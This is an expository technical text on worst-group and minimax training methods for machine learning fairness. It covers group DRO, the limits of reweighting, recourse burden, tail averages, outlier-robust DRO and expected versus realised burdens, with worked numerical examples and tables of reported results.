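To build a system that follows the peak burden rule, a designer has to train a machine learning model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until its errors on a set of training examples are small. The size of the error on one example is called its loss, which is treated here as the burden.

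Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If group $k$ supplies a share $p_k$ of the examples and has an average loss of $L_k$, this average is

$$\sum_k p_k L_k.$$

The average loss gives each group a fixed weight proportional to its size, so a small group has little influence on the model, however badly the model serves it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses a set of 4,795 bird photographs, of which only 56 show a waterbird against a land background. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would have a training accuracy of 98.8 per cent.

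### Training as a repeated game

Minimax training gives the groups adaptive weights instead. In each round, the system measures every group's loss, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and adjusts the model to reduce the newly weighted sum. A common update multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's loss and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

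The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The multipliers are $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so the new weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would raise the first group's weight to about 0.77, and a third to about 0.86. With a step size of 0.1, the first round would raise it only to about 0.51.

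This process can find weights that a designer could not have known in advance. In the earlier example with burdens of $t^2$ for A and $4(1-t)^2$ for B, the minimax setting was $t = 2/3$, and minimizing the weighted sum gave this setting only with weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. Starting from equal weights, with a step size of 1 and the best $t$ in each round, the game gets close to this setting and these weights in four rounds.

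| Round | Weight on A | Best $t$ | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The weights stop changing when the two burdens are equal, because both multipliers are then the same. Fixed weights don't adjust to the burdens. If a designer weights each group by the inverse of its size, for instance, a group of 56 counts as much as a group of 3,000, but their losses can still differ because one group may be much harder to predict than the other.

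### Randomised models and capped errors

The algorithm of Diana and colleagues plays this game exactly, in the sense that the learner finds the best possible model for the current weights in every round. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so the first model is the one that ordinary training would produce. With $K$ groups and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

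rounds bring the worst-group loss within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value. For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 6,900 rounds, each with a full training run.

Finding the best model is practical for linear regression, where a formula gives it directly. Zhou and Bassily (2024) object in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* that a designer may not realistically have a procedure that always finds the best model. Diana and colleagues accept this for classification, since no efficient algorithm minimises the number of mistakes. They minimise a smooth substitute for that number and call the result a principled heuristic.

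Because the algorithm outputs a random mixture of models, the guarantee covers only each group's *expected* error. As with the lottery between sites, the actual error can be higher, and how much higher depends on how often the system draws a model. Suppose one model has error rates of 40 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, and another has the reverse. An even mixture gives each group an expected error rate of 25 per cent. If the system draws a new model for each prediction, both groups' actual rates will be close to 25 per cent. If the designer draws once and deploys that model, one group has an error rate of 40 per cent for as long as the system runs. With linear regression, the designer can avoid this problem by averaging all the models into one. Squared error is convex, so no group's loss under the averaged model exceeds its expected loss under the random draw.

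One could also train a separate model for each group. Diana and colleagues point out that this requires groups that don't overlap, so it cannot protect women and Black defendants at the same time. Each prediction would also require knowing the person's group, which the law forbids in areas such as credit and insurance.

Their second algorithm minimises the average error while keeping every group's error below a cap $\gamma$. The learner minimises

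$$\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k) L_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data and $\lambda_k$ is an extra weight that starts at zero. After each round, $\lambda_k$ changes by the step size times $L_k - \gamma$, but never falls below zero. A group below the cap therefore keeps its ordinary influence, and a group above it gains more. The cap also breaks ties, since several models can share the lowest worst-group error and differ in their average error. The guarantee is much weaker, however. For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first algorithm needs about 70 rounds and the second about 290,000. These are upper limits, and a designer may need far fewer.

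In 2021, Diana and colleagues tested both algorithms on several public datasets and compared minimax training with a method that forces all groups to have the same error rate. One dataset, COMPAS, has 4,904 arrest records from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. With groups defined by race and by sex, the highest group error under minimax was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Under the equality method, every group had a higher error than under minimax, between 0.38 and 0.39. On a dataset of bicycle rentals grouped by season, the equality method raised the errors for winter and autumn without lowering the error for any season.

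COMPAS also shows how a cap works when one kind of mistake matters most, in this case a false positive, which means wrongly predicting that a person will reoffend. A pure minimax rule is useless for this error, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero in every group. With no cap on each group's false positive rate, the highest was about 0.37. A cap of 0 gave an overall error of 0.44, while a cap of 0.05 gave 0.39. The 0.05 cap therefore provided most of the protection with noticeably less overall error.

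On data about crime in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group, the highest group error fell to just under 0.02. Communities where white residents were the largest group started with the lowest error, 0.005, and ended slightly below the other three groups, which had almost the same error. The starting error for communities where Black residents were the largest group is given as 0.3. This may be a misprint, because if crime rates are on a scale from 0 to 1, a constant guess of 0.5 would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

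These comparisons measure error on the training data. For new data, Diana and colleagues prove a bound that depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. On a large dataset of internet connections, they found that the highest group error rose only from 0.0022 in training to 0.0029 on held-out data. Zhou and Bassily report that, for convex losses, the best achievable error bound on new data shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the total number of examples. Doubling the number of protected groups therefore requires about twice as much data for the same bound.

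The data need not be in one place. In the method of Papadaki and colleagues, hospitals keep their patient records and share only model updates and summary losses with a central server, which adjusts the weights of demographic groups. Protecting the worst-served hospital would not have the same effect as protecting the worst-served group. If 90 per cent of every hospital's patients belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B, then B has a tenth of the influence however the hospitals are weighted. Papadaki and colleagues prove that the two aims are fully compatible when each group has a hospital that treats only its members.

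### What group DRO gained and what it cost

Retraining a large neural network thousands of times is not feasible, so Sagawa and colleagues update the group weights and the network together. At each step, the system draws an example, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, and adjusts the network slightly, in proportion to that weight. This takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. They call the method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, because it prepares a model for any future mixture of the groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the objective is again the worst-group loss.

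They tested it in 2019 on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a few:

- *Waterbirds* asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water, and most landbirds against land.
- *CelebA* asks whether a celebrity has blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
- *MultiNLI* asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with a sentence that follows.

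Sagawa and colleagues first trained standard image and language networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave an average test accuracy of 97.3 per cent but only 60.0 per cent in the worst-served group, which group DRO raised to 76.9 per cent. On CelebA, ordinary training averaged 94.8 per cent but reached only 41.1 per cent in the worst-served group, and group DRO did no better. On MultiNLI, the average was 82.5 per cent, and group DRO raised accuracy in the worst-served group only slightly, from 65.7 to 66.4 per cent.

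The results changed when regularisation kept the networks from fitting every training example. Two ways to regularise a network are to penalise large parameters, known as an L2 penalty, and to stop training early. With an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual size on Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 per cent, against 21.3 per cent for ordinary training. With a penalty 1,000 times the usual size on CelebA, the figures were 86.7 and 37.8 per cent. A network that cannot fit every example has to make some errors, and ordinary training concentrates them in the smallest groups. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, but early stopping did.

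Those comparisons exaggerate group DRO's advantage, because heavy regularisation made ordinary training worse. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and included a version with fixed weights that sampled every group equally often.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
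| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Fixed weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks: 24 of 28 percentage points on Waterbirds and 36 of 41 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, they lowered both the average and the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights gave the rare group too much weight at the expense of the others, a mistake that adaptive weights can correct during training.

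Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Suppose 1,000 new bird photographs arrive in the same proportions as the training data, and waterbirds on land are the worst-served group under both methods. About 12 photographs show such birds, so a 28-point gain in accuracy on them prevents about three errors. The 3.5-point drop across all 1,000 photographs raises total errors from 30 to 65. A designer who follows the peak burden rule would accept this trade-off, but one who counts every error equally would not.

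Part of the drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds came from a correction for small groups. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. The training loss therefore understated how badly the model would perform on the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_k$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered the average from 96.6 to 93.7. When they set $C$ too high, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

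### Why reweighting can have no effect

Group DRO needed regularisation because a model that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss on all of them. Any weighted sum of the losses is then zero, and so is their maximum, so the model is optimal under every set of weights and under the peak burden rule. The weights also stop changing, because each is multiplied by $e^0 = 1$. The groups can still fare very differently on new data, but the training loss no longer reflects this.

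When many models fit the same data perfectly, the weights on the training examples often don't influence which one training finds. In one example, a linear model has three parameters, $a$, $b$ and $c$, all starting at zero. One training example requires $a = 1$, and another requires $b + c = 2$. Infinitely many settings satisfy both, including (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). But training adjusts $b$ and $c$ only in response to the second example, which affects both equally, so they stay equal and training must end at (1, 1, 1). Giving the second example ten times the weight gets $b$ and $c$ to 1 sooner, but it doesn't change where they finish.

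Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this in general for linear models with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) The result holds for both fixed and adaptive weights, provided the weights eventually settle at positive values. They extend it to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the predictions of weighted and unweighted training disappears as the width grows. Classification differs slightly because the usual loss approaches zero without reaching it and the parameters keep growing. For linear classifiers, they prove that the dividing line between the classes still ends up in the same place whatever the weights, as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

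Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. A light L2 penalty made no difference. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the three methods ended with different parameters, but none of them still fitted the data perfectly. According to their theory, if a regularised wide network still has a training loss below some small $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of an unregularised, unweighted network by at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Regularisation therefore has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably before the weights can matter.

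Researchers saw the effect before they could explain it. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most of these ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, also helped in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that in linear models that can separate the classes perfectly, the weights affect how quickly training converges, which fits the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

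The influence of a weight depends on the strength of the regularisation penalty, which has nothing to do with the reason for the weight. Byrd and Lipton call this perplexing, and it is a serious problem for an ethically weighted objective. Suppose a designer decides that harm to children should count ten times as much as harm to adults. That decision may have no effect in a network that fits all its training data and a large effect in a regularised one, where the factor of ten still doesn't determine the size of the effect.

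There is little newer evidence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats this kind of experiment on artificial two-dimensional data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and again finds that the effect of weighting fades as training continues. This supports the original finding at a similar scale but doesn't show that it holds for large modern systems.

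The theory also has limits, since Zhai and colleagues assume either a linear model or an extremely wide network, trained for a very long time. They acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but add that in most tests on real applications, reweighting methods did no better than ordinary training even with early stopping. The argument also requires a model that can bring its training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that models that generate text or other data usually cannot do this, so their training involves trade-offs between groups, and reweighting can affect the outcome.

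Zhai and colleagues suggest three remedies for models that fit every training example. The first is to collect more data or start from a network already trained on a large dataset, since the final model depends on the examples and the starting point. The second is to require a wider safety margin for small groups, so that their examples must lie further from the dividing line. The third is to use a loss function that falls towards zero more slowly, which makes the final classifier depend on the example weights again, at least in linear models.

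### Reducing the burden of wrongful refusals

All these methods reduce prediction error, which may be a poor measure of the burden a decision places on the person it affects. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) measures this burden more directly. It studies algorithmic recourse, in which a system that refuses someone a loan, for example, also tells them what they could change to be accepted. The cost of recourse is the size of that change.

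They define a group's social burden as the average cost to its qualified members, meaning those who really would repay. A qualified person whom the system accepts bears no cost. For group $s$, the burden is

$$B_s = (\text{average cost to the wrongly refused}) \times (1 - \text{TPR}_s),$$

where the true positive rate, $\text{TPR}_s$, is the share of qualified members that the system accepts. If recourse costs 4 for every refused person, a group in which the system refuses half of the qualified applicants has a burden of 2, and a group in which it refuses a tenth has a burden of 0.4. A measure that compared only the cost per refusal would rate the groups as equal. Unqualified applicants do not count at all, so they are not subjects of this objective, even though recourse costs them something too.

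Their training method, MISOB, first trains an ordinary classifier and then computes the recourse cost $b_i$ of every qualified person in the training data. It retrains the classifier with a weight on each of the $N$ examples of

$$1 + \alpha N \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j},$$

and repeats the process. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1,000 examples, a person who bears 1 per cent of the total burden gets a weight of 4, while a person with no burden keeps a weight of 1. The method does not need to know anyone's race or gender. Despite its full name, "minimax social burden", it never computes a maximum. It minimises a sum with adaptive weights that are higher for more burdened individuals, so whether the worst group's burden falls is a matter for experiment.

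The main experiment uses Adult, a 1994 US census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Barrainkua and colleagues grouped people by race, by gender, and by both. For each grouping, they tried three established recourse methods and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The table compares the untreated classifier with MISOB. The three methods propose changes of different sizes, so results are comparable only within a row.

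| Groups | Recourse method | Worst-group burden | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Growing Spheres | 4.56 → 3.01 | 0.03 → 0.85 |
| Race | Wachter | 1.28 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.16 |
| Race | CCHVAE | 6.25 → 4.03 | 0.16 → 0.42 |
| Gender | Growing Spheres | 4.73 → 2.59 | 0.54 → 0.33 |
| Gender | Wachter | 1.29 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.21 |
| Gender | CCHVAE | 6.43 → 4.18 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
| Both | Growing Spheres | 5.13 → 3.37 | 1.79 → 1.32 |
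| Both | Wachter | 1.40 → 0.98 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Both | CCHVAE | 7.37 → 5.36 | 3.53 → 2.11 |

The worst-group burden fell by 27 to 45 per cent in all nine settings. The gap between groups widened in six of them because the best-off group's burden fell even further. In the first row, for example, the best-off group's burden fell from about 4.5 to about 2.2. A designer who judged fairness by the gap alone would call these six results failures, although every group was better off. Accuracy was 81 per cent for the untreated classifier and 81 or 82 per cent for MISOB, a difference too small to be meaningful.

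The other baseline randomly changes some of the classifier's decisions to equalise the groups' true positive rates. It raised the worst-group burden in eight of the nine settings. In all six settings that involve gender, the reported true positive rate was 0.00 with no gap between groups, so the method equalised the groups by accepting almost no qualified people from any of them.

MISOB's results look less impressive given how weak its starting classifier was. With people grouped by race, that classifier accepted only 27 per cent of qualified people in the worst-served group, and MISOB raised this to between 48 and 59 per cent. Since only qualified people can receive extra weight, the method pushes the classifier towards accepting more people in general. Giving the same extra weight to every qualified person might have produced much of the gain, but Barrainkua and colleagues did not test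 this. They found that values of $\alpha$ above 0.5 could reduce accuracy.

The worst-group burden also fell in all twelve settings on two credit datasets, but these results deserve less confidence. One dataset has only 1,000 records, and the spread between runs was often larger than the improvement. On the other, which had equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the classifiers were right only 51 to 59 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

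The measure of difficulty is another weakness. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that keeping a steady job for two more years is much harder for someone in precarious work than for someone with a secure career. But their experiments measure difficulty as the geometric distance between a person's current data and the recommended data, which is the same for both people. The group with the highest measured burden may therefore not be the group that finds recourse hardest. They leave more realistic measures to future work.

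## Does protecting the worst-off group protect the most affected person?

Protecting the worst-off group does not necessarily protect the most affected person, because worst-group methods compare groups by their average burden, and an average can hide one very high burden. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. In A, 99 people bear 0.1 and one person bears 9, so the average is 0.189. Everyone in B bears 0.3. A worst-group rule therefore prioritizes B, although the most affected person is in A.

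A model can even score better under this rule while making that person much worse off. Suppose a new model lowers every burden in B to 0.28 and raises the burden of 9 to 18. A's average rises to 0.279, still below B's, so the worst-group loss falls from 0.3 to 0.28. But the total burden rises from 48.9 to 55.9 and the peak doubles, so the new model is worse by both the sum and the maximum.

If the designers split A so that the most affected person belonged to a group of at most 44, that group's average would exceed 0.3 and the rule would give it priority. But they would need to know which characteristics set that person apart, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation,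 which make 2,520 combinations. The paper notes that each combination may need a large sample that is hard to obtain, and that it is unclear where designers should stop dividing. If the data required grows in proportion to the number of groups, as in the bound that Zhou and Bassily report, going from four groups to 2,520 would take about 630 times as much data.

### Why systems seldom minimise the individual maximum

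If every group has one member, the worst-group rule becomes the peak burden rule. Learned systems seldom use one-member groups because a training set usually contains only a few noisy observations of each person.

Suppose everyone's true burden is 5, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The largest error is about 2.5 on average among 100 people and about 4.9 among a million, so the highest measured burden is about 7.5 in the small population and 9.9 in the large one, although everyone is equally well off.

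Suppose one person in the million has a true burden of 8. About 1,350 of the others will have measured burdens above 8 by chance. A system that helps whoever has the highest measurement will almost certainly help the wrong person.

Averaging 100 measurements of each person reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The highest average among the others is then about 5.5, so the person at 8 stands out. Minimising the individual maximum is therefore realistic when a system observes each person often, for instance with a noise meter at every house. Averaging over a group of 100 people reduces the standard deviation just as much, but it also shrinks the most affected person's extra burden from 3 to 0.03. Group averages are therefore useful for burdens that members share, but they conceal a burden that falls on one member.

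If a system makes one decision about each of 1,000 people, and each decision is either right or wrong, the largest number of mistakes about any one person is 1 unless the system is perfect. The maximum is therefore the same for a system that makes one mistake as for one that makes 900.

### The tail average

A designer can compromise by minimising the tail average, which is the mean burden of the worst-off fraction $\rho$ of people. It is also called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For burdens $b$, it equals

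$$\min_{c}\left[\,c + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(b-c,\,0)\bigr]\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population. The best threshold $c$ is the burden at the edge of the worst-off fraction.

Suppose ten people bear 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The worst-off fifth bears 4 and 6, so the tail average is 5. With $c = 3$, the formula also gives 5, because the excesses are 1 and 3, their average over all ten people is 0.4, and $3 + 0.4/0.2 = 5$. Thresholds of 2 and 6 give higher values, 5.5 and 6. If $\rho = 1$, the tail average is the ordinary average, which is 2 here. If $\rho$ covers only one person, the tail average is the maximum.

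The tail average limits the average burden of large groups, including those that nobody has labelled. No group with at least 10 per cent of the population can have a higher average burden than the worst-off 10 per cent. Among the 200 people in A and B, the worst-off 10 per cent are the person who bears 9 and 19 people who bear 0.3, with an average of 0.735. Any group of 20 or more people therefore averages 0.735 or less, whether its members share a religion, a street or a rare illness. The change that doubled the highest burden would raise the tail average to 1.166, so a designer who minimised the tail average would reject it.

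The guarantee does not extend to smaller groups, and a tail average can still hide an extreme burden. In a tail of five people, the average burden is 2 if each person bears 2, and also if four bear 0.25 and one bears 9. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) reports that the tail average can miss discrimination for a similar reason, and proposes comparing the shapes of the groups' tails using statistical methods developed for rare extremes.

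### Users who leave after poor service

Machine learning researchers took up this kind of guarantee partly because unequal service can grow worse over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a service that retrains its model on data from its current users. After each round, a group's size becomes

$$\text{current users} \times \text{share who stay} + \text{new users},$$

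and the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

Suppose the share of users who stay each round is 1 minus the error rate, and 1,000 new users join each group every round. A group with an error rate of 20 per cent settles at 5,000 users, while a group with an error rate of 40 per cent settles at 2,500. In ordinary training, the smaller group has less influence on the next model, so its error rate can rise and drive more of its members away.

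Even a system that starts out fair may not stay fair. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which a system must make a single prediction for two equally large groups, whose correct answers are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared error, so ordinary training predicts 0 and serves both groups equally well. They prove that this balance is unstable if the share of each group that stays falls exponentially with its loss. A small chance difference in group sizes moves the prediction towards the larger group's answer, more of the smaller group leaves, and the difference grows.

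Their remedy is closely related to the tail average. Training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the square of the excess above it. If the designer knows a lower limit on the smallest group's share of users, this objective is an upper bound on every group's average loss, even when nobody knows who belongs to which group. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training usually served one of them much worse after about 300 rounds, while the remedy kept its accuracy at about 80 per cent.

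They also tested the idea on autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets that another research team had classified as African-American or Standard American English. They trained ten systems, five with each method, on different mixtures of the two dialects. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then retyped ten tweets with one of the systems and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The team used the 1,000 responses to simulate which users would stay over many rounds, because running a live service would have cost too much. The robust method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

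This was an early demonstration, and its evidence about real users is indirect. The workers copied tweets assigned to them, whatever dialect they spoke, and nobody left a service. The systems were also very simple, predicting each word from only the previous one. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to groups that have suffered discrimination.

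### Outliers

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and still be robust to bad data. A mislabeled record can look exactly like the record of someone the model serves badly, since both have a high loss.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this problem on the COMPAS data about rearrest. Training on the tail was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. The team then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five steps, each time dropping the 200 that an ordinary model fitted worst, and tail training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training became only slightly worse, but tail training became much worse again.

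The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because the researchers knew which records were wrong. Many of the first 1,000 records may have been correct. Some people are rearrested even though their records suggest a low risk, and deleting their records makes any prediction task easier.

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, discards the highest-loss fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch and applies the tail objective to the remaining examples. If a batch of ten has losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 30, the worst fifth averages 17. If DORO discards the example with a loss of 30, the two highest remaining losses average 3.5.

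The table shows the per cent accuracy in the worst-served group. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tail average | Tail average with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO improved on the plain tail average in all three tasks, but on COMPAS its advantage over ordinary training was very small. The plain tail average also reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.0 to 82.8 per cent. The method still needed group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used on a separate set of examples to choose the best model from each training run. They found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

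They present DORO as a positive answer to the open question. For large groups that seems fair, although the general guarantee is weak. It limits the worst group's loss to the larger of three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the mean squared loss. With $\rho = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the second figure is about 6, several times the typical loss. For an individual, the method can remove protection entirely. If a designer discards the worst 0.5 per cent of the 200 people in groups A and B, the one person discarded is the person who bears 9.

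In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) avoid the conflict by changing what the model is robust against. They object that tail objectives give extra weight to extreme data points, including corrupted ones. Their method protects against small shifts in the data, such as slightly different incomes or blood pressures, and they prove that it works even if an adversary has replaced a small fraction of the training examples. But for the models they study, this objective is equivalent to an average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so it gives no special protection to a badly served minority whose data have not shifted.

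### Groups of a minimum size

*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) keeps the aim of protecting every group above a given size and applies it to hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their records. One threshold $c$ applies to all the hospitals, so the tail can include many patients from one hospital and few from another. If each hospital protected its own worst-off tenth instead, a hospital that served everyone well would have as much influence as one that served many patients badly. The guarantee also covers groups defined after the model is in use. Because a pure tail average ignores everybody below the threshold, the paper adds a small multiple of the ordinary average to keep the model from harming them needlessly.

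They also point out that below some critical group size, the best model under such an objective gives every possible answer the same probability. For example, suppose that 100 people have identical records, that 90 of them will repay a loan and 10 will not, and that the model must assign all of them the same probability $p$ of repaying. The usual loss is $-\ln p$ for those who repay and $-\ln(1-p)$ for those who do not. Ordinary training gives $p = 0.9$, which is correct, but each of the 10 people who default then has a loss of 2.3. If the objective counts only the worst-off 10 per cent, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives everyone a loss of 0.69. This lowers the worst losses but ignores the 90 per cent repayment rate. If the objective counts the worst-off 50 per cent, the best choice is $p = 0.8$.

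To use these methods, a designer must know how small the smallest group is. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest estimating this from randomised answers. Each participant tosses a coin and gives their true gender if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. No single answer reveals anyone's gender, but if a share $\beta$ answers "female", the true share is about $2\beta - 1/2$. If 40 per cent answer "female", about 30 per cent are. This works for a group the designer has already thought of, but it doesn't show how small an unsuspected group might be.

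The comparison covered several methods whose only information about the groups is the size of the smallest one. That group ranged from 2.7 per cent of the data for Law School, a dataset about bar exam results, to 9.5 per cent for COMPAS. The groups combined gender with race, or with age for CelebA. The table shows percentage accuracy for the worst-served group.

| Method | Adult | Law School | COMPAS | CelebA |
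|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Tail average | 69.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto fairness | 76.9 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 90.3 |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 79.8 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 91.1 |
| Minimax training with group labels | 81.2 | 78.7 | 63.9 | 91.6 |

Blind Pareto fairness gives extra weight to examples with high losses but keeps a minimum weight on all the others. Intrinsic reweighting, which Li and colleagues propose, considers more than an example's own loss. It estimates whether a training step on each example would also reduce the losses in the tail, and gives zero weight to examples that would not help. An easy example can therefore receive a high weight if it teaches the model something that the worst-served people need. The method performed almost as well as training with group labels on every dataset.

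A small tail gives a stronger guarantee in theory but often a worse model in practice. On COMPAS, the plain tail average had an overall accuracy of only 53 per cent, which is close to guessing and fits the example with $p = 0.5$. It reached 68.5 per cent on the same data in the DORO experiments, but there the researchers had chosen the tail size by trial. On CelebA, they got the best results with tails far larger than the smallest group, which made up only 0.8 per cent of the data.

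Li and colleagues' table has no row for ordinary training, so it does not show how much any of these methods helps. In the DORO experiments, ordinary training reached 68.8 per cent in the worst-served COMPAS group, higher than any figure in the COMPAS column above. The two experiments grouped people differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Expected burden and realised burden

Choosing between models at random can lower the highest expected burden when no single model can. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that if the burden is a mistake that either happens or does not, a fixed model's tail average is its average error divided by the tail fraction $\rho$, up to a limit of 1. With a tail of 10 per cent, error rates of 3 and 5 per cent give tail averages of 30 and 50 per cent, so minimising the tail average is the same as minimising the average. But suppose two models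 each misjudge one of ten people, and not the same one. The worst-off tenth has an error rate of 1 under either model. If one of the two is chosen at random with equal probability, two people each have a 50 per cent chance of being misjudged, so the tail average of expected errors is 0.5, although one person is still misjudged every time.

The even lottery between X and Y in the siting example has the same structure. Each resident's expected burden is 5, below the 6 they would each bear under Z, yet one of them always ends up bearing 10. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place facilities, writes the two ways of scoring a lottery as

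$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[b_i] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i b_i\bigr].$$

The left-hand score is the highest expected burden, and the right-hand score is the average realised peak, which can never be lower than the left-hand score. The table adds a gamble in which both residents bear 0 or both bear 10, with equal chances.

| Option | Expected burdens | Highest expected burden | Average realised peak |
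|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Lottery between X and Y | (5, 5) | 5 | 10 |
| Both bear 0 or both bear 10 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Z | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

In a 1967 reply to Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond made the best-known case for considering expected burdens. If only one of two people can escape a burden, and both have an equal claim, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them. The average realised peak is 10 for both X and the lottery, so it does not capture this difference.

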